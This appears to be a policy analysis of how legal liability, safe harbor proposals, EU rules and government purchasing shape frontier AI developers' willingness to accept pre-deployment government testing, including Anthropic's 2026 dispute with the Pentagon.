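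For now, the leading AI developers probably give Gold Eagle more than they get from it. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part because the company had promised officials advance access to threat intelligence (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). The order also sets up the clearinghouse separately from model testing, so a developer might be able to join one without the other. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that refuse the testing framework may find it harder to get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. If officials withheld warnings from those companies, the warnings would become a reward for being tested.

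Companies also worry about what happens to the flaws they report. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether their reports would qualify for protection under the 2015 information-sharing law, which was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, said the lack of detail about protections could make companies hesitate, especially when a flaw has no fix yet. A thief who broke into the database would also find what Moussouris called "the bug jackpot," many unfixed flaws in one place.

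### Leaks, trade secrets and spies

Model testing carries similar risks. An attacker who obtained the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic showed their testers would learn how the companies' defenses work, and a competitor could learn about a product before its launch. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) thought developers had good reasons to accept two or three weeks of testing by CAISI, including the bad publicity they would face if they skipped it and cyberattacks followed. But they warned that developers may conclude that "cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership" unless officials handle the information carefully.

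The June order makes confidentiality more important because the government may have a model for up to 30 days before other partners see it. Ropes & Gray advised developers to study the confidentiality terms closely before opting in, but outsiders cannot judge these terms because the White House kept the finished framework secret. The firm also noted that the choice of trusted partners could affect competition, since some companies would get the most capable models before others.

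Secrecy can also make the findings less useful. Levi and colleagues advised developers to plan for security clearances so their staff can take part in classified evaluations. If only a few cleared employees are allowed to read a result, they may struggle to tell the company's other engineers what needs fixing.

Some critics worry more about what the government will do with its access. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argued that the clearinghouse "expands state visibility into proprietary algorithms and weights." Ropes & Gray pointed out that the NSA's leading role in the June order could cause trouble for foreign developers in their home countries. Governments openly say that they, too, want to learn from the tests. UK AISI says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help companies strengthen their systems. NIST says CAISI's agreements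 should also give the government a clear view of international competition in AI.

The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it may want to use a flaw or hacking technique instead of helping others defend against it. For years it exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows this way. Its tool for doing so leaked in 2017, and other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Nothing comparable is known to have come out of AI testing, but a developer that submits an unusually good hacking model has to consider that it could.

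A worried developer can protect itself by showing testers less. It would probably withhold its most sensitive material first, such as descriptions of its safeguards and lists of their known weaknesses. Anthropic said this kind of material had saved testers from "searching blindly," so a developer that withheld it would learn less from the test.

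## Liability: whether a test protects a developer or exposes it

Information that a developer and government testers share with each other can be used in a lawsuit. No American law shields a developer from liability because a government tested its model. If the model causes harm, courts will apply the ordinary rules of negligence and product liability, and the test report could help either side.

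### What an injured person must prove

To win a negligence case, the person suing must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. California, where several frontier developers are based, holds people and companies responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill," according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of a bill on certifying AI.

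Judges have sometimes expressed reasonable care as a calculation. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an accident times the loss it would cause. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why knowledge matters. A company that learns of a danger has a higher estimate of the probability, so it has to take precautions that it could reasonably have skipped before.

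Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. A manufacturer can be liable for a defectively made unit however careful it was. In claims about design or missing warnings, many courts ask whether a safer design was practical and whether the company knew, or should have known, about the danger. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself. That was an early ruling in one case, and it concerned a consumer app, not a model that a criminal had misused.

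In a misuse case, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. This argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and a tester's warning makes it hard to deny that it was.

### A warning before launch

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model has a flaw that would help criminals shut down hospital computers. If the flaw exists, there is a 2 percent chance that someone will exploit it and do $5 billion of damage. A test costs $1 million and always finds the flaw, and a repair costs $20 million, mostly in lost sales, and always works. (All the numbers are invented.)

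| Precaution | Expected cost | Expected harm prevented | Negligent to skip it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair without testing | $20 million | $5 million | No |
| Test, then repair if necessary | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Repair after the test finds the flaw | $20 million | $100 million | Yes |

Now suppose a government tester finds the flaw and reports it two weeks before the launch. The developer releases the model on schedule without fixing the flaw, and criminals use it to attack hospitals. The hospitals' lawyers can use the report to show that the developer knew about the danger and that preventing it would have cost a fifth of the expected harm. They could also ask for punitive damages, which courts award for especially bad conduct, such as consciously disregarding other people's safety.

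A company's own tests can be damaging evidence against it, as Ford's were in litigation over the Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and engineers knew of inexpensive fixes. After a 1972 crash killed a driver and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, a California jury awarded the passenger $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, relying partly on the crash tests.

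The report would help the developer if the developer had acted on the warning. Suppose it fixed the flaw, the testers tried again and failed, and criminals later got in by a method nobody had thought of. The developer could then show the jury that it had invited skilled outsiders to attack the model and fixed what they found. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards would have left this kind of record.

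The case is harder when the developer thinks the tester is exaggerating the danger, much as Anthropic played down the technique behind the Fable 5 shutdown. If the developer wrote down its reasons before the launch, it might still persuade a jury that its judgment was reasonable, even though it turned out to be wrong. Without a written explanation, it would look as though it had ignored the warning.

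The developer could also refuse the test. Then no report would prove what it knew, but the second row of the table shows that refusing could itself be negligent when a test is cheap and likely to work. The hospitals would have to prove what the test would have found, which is much harder than producing a report. Refusing can therefore still help a developer avoid liability, which adds to the reasons described earlier why a firm may prefer not to look for problems.

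### Getting the results into court

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including emails about a test. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that plaintiffs might subpoena the information about software flaws that companies share through the government's clearinghouse. Records of model tests carry the same risk.

A company can sometimes keep a private test confidential by having its lawyers commission the test for legal advice. It usually loses that protection if it gives the results to a government agency, because most federal courts don't let a company share a privileged document with officials and still withhold it from everyone else. This makes a developer's most candid internal findings the riskiest to share with CAISI or UK AISI.

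A federal court rule also encourages repairs after an accident by generally barring plaintiffs from using the repair to prove that the product was defective. The rule doesn't cover warnings that came before anyone was hurt, such as those from pre-deployment testing.

If CAISI tests a model in a classified setting, the government may refuse to release the results to injured people, and the developer may be unable to use a favorable result in its defense. Even a result the developer can disclose may do little to help its defense. UK AISI, for example, doesn't certify models, so a lawyer could not truthfully tell a jury that the institute had approved one.

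### When a voluntary test becomes the expected one

Courts often look at what other companies in an industry do. If nearly every frontier developer lets a government test its models, a jury may conclude that a careful developer would have done the same. Ropes & Gray wrote that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care." This can happen without legislation, because an injured person's lawyer can cite competitors' participation as evidence that the defendant should have participated too.

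But a court can find a company negligent even if it followed industry custom. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied one at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A court could likewise find a few days of testing too little for a very dangerous model, even if every developer allowed testers only that long.

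The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, made a similar point about certification, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It argued that a company that follows a certifier's meaningful standards can already argue in court that it met its duty of care, and that a court can disregard poor standards. The group was opposing a special defense for developers that would have left its members with fewer cases, but its description of the law is sound.

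The standard of care affects a developer's decision to volunteer much as reputation does. Refusing a test that every other company took would look bad to a jury, so once its rivals have signed, a developer has a legal reason to sign too. It has less reason to accept more testing than they accept. The first few days would already let it say that it had followed industry practice, while extra weeks would produce more written warnings, each of which it would have to fix or explain. A company that reliably fixes what testers find has less to fear from a longer test.

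### What insurers ask for

Insurers could reward deeper testing with lower premiums for developers. Some already use tests, though mostly when insuring businesses that use AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, and it assesses each tool before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links its insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard.

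These insurers want to know how often a particular tool will make mistakes or leak data in a customer's business. A government finding on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon would not help them much in estimating that. Other insurers prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, the standard forms that many American insurers use for business liability policies have included optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. There is no public sign that any insurer gives a discount for a CAISI or UK AISI test.

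### Proposals to trade testing for protection

Several legislators have proposed giving developers some legal protection in return for testing or disclosure. The table compares the main proposals, including three versions of one California bill.

| Proposal | What a developer must do | Protection for the developer | Outside testing | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Get the model certified by a private body that the state has designated | A defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Yes, on the certifier's terms | Replaced |
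| California SB 813, May 2025 | The same | A presumption of reasonable care, which evidence can overcome | Yes, on the certifier's terms | Replaced |
| California SB 813, 2026 | Nothing; assessment is voluntary | None in the July 2026 version | Optional | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| RISE Act of 2025 (US Senate) | Publish technical documents and warn professional users about known failures | Immunity from many suits over professionals' use of AI, except for reckless or willful misconduct | None | Introduced June 2025; not enacted |
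| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and report, or use one of two substitutes | No liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Optional | In a Senate committee in spring 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Hire a licensed verifier, if it is one of the largest developers | None | Compulsory | Pending in September 2026 |

SB 813 originally offered the most protection. The March 2025 version would have given a certified model's developer, and any business that used the model, a complete defense unless their own misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not win damages from the company or the developer.

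The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, then agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) shows that the presumption was still in the May version. It was gone by July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a bill that would have created a commission to write standards for AI auditors. The bill listed no defense for developers but provided that nobody would be liable solely for failing to meet a standard. A plaintiff could presumably still offer the failure as evidence.

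Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill, SB 813, along with AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register with the state. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a voluntary framework and says it takes effect on January 1. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them.

Immunity had not won the industry's support in 2025 either. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill even when it offered the complete defense. They objected to its vague criteria and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. The groups' opposition shows that companies won't welcome legal relief if they distrust the people who decide who gets it. It doesn't show how much a frontier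 developer would have valued the defense, because trade groups have many members that would never need protection from liability for a catastrophe.

The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, would protect developers from liability when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. The professional would remain responsible for using it carefully. In return, a developer would have to publish a description of its model and the instructions that shape the model's behavior, and update its documents when it discovered new kinds of failure. The bill would not require outside testing, so it gives developers no reason to let CAISI test their models.

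### The Illinois bill and the federal agreements

The Illinois bill is the most closely tied to government testing. It covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, either through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by the AI that would be a crime if a person did it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer with a suitable safety protocol could qualify for protection by making an agreement with a federal agency. The developer would have to give the agency access to its frontier models, help it evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market.

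These terms look a lot like those of a CAISI agreement. The last one would even encourage the publicity that CAISI's announcements lack, though it would not require it. The bill would not require a minimum number of days of testing, access to a model without its safeguards, a good result, or a fix after a bad one. A developer could therefore earn the protection by signing an agreement and undergoing a shallow test.

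A deeper test might weaken the protection, because the bill would not cover harm that a developer caused recklessly. In the hospital example, the tester's warning is the best evidence of recklessness. Once warned, the developer would have to repair the flaw or risk losing protection it would have kept if the testers had never found the flaw. That result is sensible after the test, but beforehand it gives a developer a reason to choose testers who will not look very hard.

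OpenAI backed SB 3444, and Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The bill offered only a conditional shield, so a more carefully worded question might have produced a closer result. The bill had also stalled in the legislature, where the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) still listed February 18 as the date of the last action in April. In May the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits of large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported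 it.

### Verification without protection

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require outside assessment of the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted records. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

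The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the plaintiff proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be the only way to persuade small firms to do the work, since a single billion-dollar judgment would bankrupt them. But it would also leave a careless verifier with little to fear from victims, though it could lose its license.

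The sponsors' summary lists no such immunity for developers. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but it preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, so ordinary negligence suits should survive. The bill would also create a lot of evidence for those suits, in documents that lawyers would turn to first after a disaster. A developer would have 14 days to explain in writing what it would do about a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

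LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Congress was slow with AI bills in general. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that none of them had reached the House floor.

### Modest relief in Europe

The European Union gives developers limited legal advantages for signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code sets out ways to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act imposes duties such as documenting the model and respecting copyright on everyone who sells general-purpose AI models in the EU, and further safety duties on those who make the most capable ones. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter usually calls for testing by independent outside evaluators.

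A company that signs can rely on the Code to show compliance with the Act. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the Code, while companies that did not sign would have to justify their own methods and could expect more requests for information. It also promised to be patient in the first year with signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when it sets fines, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a modest reduction could be valuable to a large company.

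| Company | Response in summer 2025 | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Signed all chapters | Broadly supportive, though not of every detail |
| Google | Signed all chapters | Wanted Europeans to have access to good AI tools, but feared slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Supported AI safety but called the copyright terms an overreach |
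| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and measures that it said went well beyond the AI Act |

Most frontier developers signed, but the relief may not have been the main reason. Meta and xAI had to meet the same legal duties as everyone else, so signing added less to a company's costs than a wholly voluntary program would. Signing also offered companies a ready-made way to comply and a friendlier regulator. The relief was not enough to persuade Meta to sign or xAI to accept copyright terms it disliked. Neither refusal was mainly about outside testing, and xAI accepted the chapter that calls for it.

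Signing also gives a developer no defense if someone injured by its model sues. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A developer that does business in Europe therefore has to expect that it may have to disclose its test results.

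Instead of complying itself, a developer could also qualify for the Illinois bill's protection from lawsuits by accepting the EU's safety and security requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all signed the Code's safety and security chapter by the time the bill appeared. The bill would have protected them for something they had already done, without getting any additional testing in return.

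### Arguments over a safe harbor

Supporters of a safe harbor want developers to be candid. A developer that doesn't fear lawsuits can show testers its failed defenses and internal warnings, the material most likely to lead them to a serious problem. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the original SB 813 also argued that legal clarity would encourage companies to follow the latest safety practices, while government agencies struggle to keep pace with the technology.

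The terms of a safe harbor matter more than the amount of protection it offers. In an earlier example, a developer expected to save 30 by making a mandate less likely, so it accepted a light test costing 25 and refused a deeper one costing 35. Suppose a safe harbor is worth another 15. If any test qualifies, the developer gains 20 from the light test and 10 from the deeper one, so it still chooses the light test. If only the deeper test qualifies, the developer gains 5 from the light test and 10 from the deeper one, so it chooses the deeper test.

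American law already makes a distinction of this kind for medical devices. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed injury suits over a device that FDA had cleared because it resembled an older one. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked similar suits over a device that had gone through FDA's full approval process, which took about 1,200 hours. The Court based these rulings on a statute, not on the effort each review took, and FDA can keep a device off the market, which CAISI cannot do with a model. Still, the cases show that legal protection can depend on a thorough review. That protection also means a patient injured by a fully approved device may get no compensation.

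Opponents think a safe harbor would remove developers' best reason to be careful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that a certified developer would have little economic reason to keep looking for new dangers. It also argued that businesses using the developer's model would have a reason not to look at all, since knowing about a danger might expose them to a claim of intentional harm. Certifiers that compete for customers might also lower their standards. A coalition that included Tech Equity and the Children's Advocacy Institute preferred to require AI companies to accept regulation, as other makers of dangerous products do.

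The objection about competing certifiers does not apply to CAISI or UK AISI, which don't charge developers or need to attract them as clients. But both need developers' cooperation, and CAISI has little money, so they could have trouble refusing a company that wanted the protection after a quick test. The argument that protection would reduce the pressure lawsuits put on developers is strong for ordinary harms, where a court can make a developer pay for the damage. It is weaker for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer that expected a disaster to bankrupt it would not be much more careful to avoid one ten times as large.

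Congress could also bar test reports as evidence in lawsuits without protecting developers from being sued. By law, nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a plane crash as evidence in a suit for damages. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a similar rule for its investigations of building collapses. Victims can still sue and use other evidence of what happened. A rule like this for AI tests would make developers less afraid of written warnings. But it would also make those warnings easier to ignore, and a developer that had followed all its testers' recommendations could not show a jury the report.

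## Government purchasing as reward and penalty

Governments can also use their purchasing to encourage testing. They buy AI for offices, laboratories and armies, and they could refuse to buy a model until a government body had tested it. A developer that refused the test would lose those sales, even though accepting it would not change the developer's legal duties or liability.

### A condition or a hope

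A government can make testing a formal condition of a contract, so that a developer that refuses the test cannot win the contract. Even without a formal condition, a developer may agree to testing because it hopes officials will favor a company that has cooperated with them.

Suppose a contract would earn a developer 40 in profit. If testing is the only condition for getting it, the developer will accept either test from the earlier example, the light one costing 25 or the deeper one costing 35. If testing is optional and the developer thinks cooperating will raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, cooperating adds only 4 to its expected profit, which is less than either test costs.

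A formal condition also prevents free riding, because a developer that refuses loses its own contract whatever its rivals do. But a developer that doesn't want government business can ignore the condition. The government must also be willing to go without the product, which is difficult when the company that refuses has the best model.

### Energy Star computers

The best-known American precedent is Energy Star, an energy-efficiency program that EPA launched for computers in June 1992. According to GCN's *Green's salad days* (2007), the agency had found that telling people to turn off their computers did little good, so it endorsed the automatic power-saving features that manufacturers were putting into laptops. From June 1993, manufacturers whose desktop computers met the standard could use a logo on their products and in advertising.

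President Clinton made this voluntary standard a condition of federal purchasing in April 1993. His order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), called the government the world's largest buyer of computer equipment. From October 18, all microcomputers, monitors and associated printers that agencies bought had to meet EPA's requirements, though agencies could make exceptions. *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market* describes a change among federal technology managers, who had previously concentrated on computing performance and their agencies' missions.

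By the end of the 1990s, most new computers and nearly all new monitors and printers sold in the United States met the standard. Histories of the program usually give the order some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. *Asleep on the job* reports that EPA had already recruited 18 firms, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, in the program's early days. The technology existed, it cost little to add, and the logo might have attracted private customers anyway. Every manufacturer faced the order at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

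The government also had a financial reason to enforce its condition. GCN calculated that switching off idle equipment would save about $80 a year per machine, which comes to more than $100 million a year across the 1.5 million personal computers the government owned in 1993. An agency that insists on a tested AI model gets no such saving and may have to wait longer for the model.

Even a very large customer can only buy what manufacturers sell. In 2001, President Bush ordered agencies to buy, where possible, products that used no more than one watt on standby. Too few desktop computers qualified, so officials set a three-watt limit for desktops.

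For many years the Energy Star label also depended on manufacturers' own statements about their products. In 2010 GAO investigators obtained it for 15 invented products, including an alarm clock that ran on gasoline. EPA then began requiring independent certification. A purchasing condition can therefore spread a standard quickly without ensuring that anyone checks compliance properly, and a rule that only required developers to have a testing agreement would have the same weakness.

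### The cost of a security authorization

Suppliers spend a lot to meet the government's security rules. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has set security requirements for the cloud services that agencies use. A company usually has to document its defenses, hire an outside assessor and keep reporting problems after approval. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Authorization has often taken a year or more, although the government began a faster process in 2025.

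AI developers have accepted this burden. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude received authorization at FedRAMP's highest level in June 2025. Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting before a Pentagon agency cleared it to support top secret projects, far longer than the few days or weeks UK AISI typically spends testing a model. But Anthropic could still sell its ordinary products to everyone else during those months, whereas a long pre-deployment test could delay a launch to all its customers.

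Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, considered extending FedRAMP to AI developers themselves. Their RAND study drew on seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Under the scheme they outline, a developer that wanted federal customers would submit a security plan and undergo an outside assessment, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. The government could suspend or revoke the developer's authorization if the developer failed to meet the requirements.

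Mitch and colleagues expected this to produce more compliance than an industry-run certificate but less than a law. Developers that did not want federal business could stay out, and others might do the same if the requirements were very strict. EPA had the same difficulty with Performance Track, since the government can ask only for as much as its business is worth to the company. The scheme would mainly protect models from theft and tampering, so a developer could pass by guarding its model well even if the model would help a customer build a weapon.

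### What buyers required in 2026

Existing rules for AI purchases already require some testing, but mostly of how an agency will use a product.

| Rule or practice | What it requires | Government test before public release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House budget office guidance, April 2025 | Agencies must test AI before relying on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety | No |
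| White House budget office guidance, December 2025 | Contracts for language models must include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality | No |
| Pentagon memorandum, January 2026 | AI contracts must allow "any lawful use" | No |
| Pentagon practice for Claude | The military and cloud companies test each new model before operational use | No |
| California executive order, March 2026 | State officials must propose certifications in which vendors explain their safeguards | No |

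None of these makes a CAISI evaluation a condition of sale, and neither does the June 2026 executive order. A particular contract may include such a condition, or the framework the White House has kept secret may mention purchasing.

The budget office's April 2025 guidance makes sense for an agency buying a tool to help decide who gets benefits. The agency needs to know whether the tool makes mistakes with the agency's records, which a general test of the model's hacking skills would not show. But the agency can run its test long after the developer has released the model to everyone else, so the test gives the public no early protection.

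Governor Gavin Newsom's order in California dealt with different dangers. It told state officials to propose ways for vendors to describe their policies on illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Describing a policy is a much smaller burden for a company than giving access to an unreleased model, but the description could still matter in a lawsuit if the company did not follow its own policy.

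The Pentagon's procedure for Claude comes closest to a compulsory government test. Military evaluators give a model tasks that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation and cannot see the prompts. These are good conditions for independent testing, but the evaluation protects the military as a customer. A model could fail it and remain on sale to the public.

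The Pentagon plan that Axios described in May 2026 would have made testing an actual condition of purchase by federal, state and local governments. It too would have applied only to government use, not to public release.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon shows that a government can use its purchasing power for purposes largely unrelated to testing.

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for military users to allow work such as offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically.

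In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that the company's training and testing of Claude gave it no confidence that the model was safe for these uses. He thought the technology was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

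Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not give in within three days, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

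Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them six months to switch. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon reasonably did not want to depend on a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had suggested that officials could call in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. But the Pentagon could have bought a different model, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

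Testing had little to do with the government's decision. Michael had warned of hidden biases and backdoors, but the Pentagon's official record did not explain why its own evaluations of new models would fail to detect sabotage. Anthropic had also been giving the government early access to its models since 2024, which did not protect the company when it refused a contract term. A developer that volunteers for testing to win contracts has to consider that officials may later want something other than testing.

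The government's need for Anthropic's products weakened the ban. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had started using it. Officials who want a model this much would also find it hard to reject one over its developer's refusal to undergo a long safety test.

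Some government users have also wanted weaker safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to adapt the model to its needs. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so the change was probably sensible. But it means one part of the government may be asking a developer to relax the same kind of safeguards that another part is testing.

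### The courts disagree

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled largely for the company on August 27. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them and had not first given it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

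On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave officials enough reason to doubt its reliability in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

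The two rulings can both stand for now. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from the defense purchases that the second designation covers, but Judge Lin's ruling prevents agencies from carrying out the president's wider ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

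The appeals court's decision could affect developers that have no dispute with the Pentagon. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk. If a supplier's honest statement of its limits can count, a developer has a reason to be less open with officials about what its model should not do, and testers depend on that openness.

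### How much the business is worth

Federal contracts are small compared with what leading developers earn. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $19 billion a year in March. The table compares the amounts at stake with that figure. The last row uses $2 billion as a cautious reading of Anthropic's statement to the court that it might lose "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026.

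| What Anthropic could lose | Amount | Share of $19 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its Pentagon agreement, at the maximum value | $100 million a year | 0.5% |
| Recurring revenue that its head of public sector expected to lose immediately | More than $150 million a year | 0.8% |
| Total losses if the government's measures stood | At least $2 billion in 2026 | About 11% |

The second figure comes from a court statement quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. All these estimates come from Anthropic, which was trying to show a judge how badly it would be harmed, so they may be high.

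These shares of revenue soon shrank. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $47 billion by the middle of the year, which would make the Pentagon agreement worth about 0.2 percent of revenue. The true proportion is somewhat higher, because Anthropic's revenue figures include the share that cloud companies keep when they sell Claude. But the company could easily do without the money, since, according to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand by October.

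Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a Pentagon agreement with the same $200 million ceiling. That sum is even smaller relative to revenue for Google, whose parent company takes in roughly $400 billion a year.

These numbers give a rough idea of how much testing the government could obtain by making it a condition of purchase. Anthropic's revenue is running at $47 billion a year, or about $900 million a week. If delaying a new model reduced that revenue by a tenth for as long as the delay lasted, each week would cost the company about $90 million, nearly as much as the Pentagon agreement could bring in over a year. The tenth is a guess, and some customers would buy later, which would reduce the loss. Still, a company that considered only the contract might accept a few days of extra testing but refuse several weeks.

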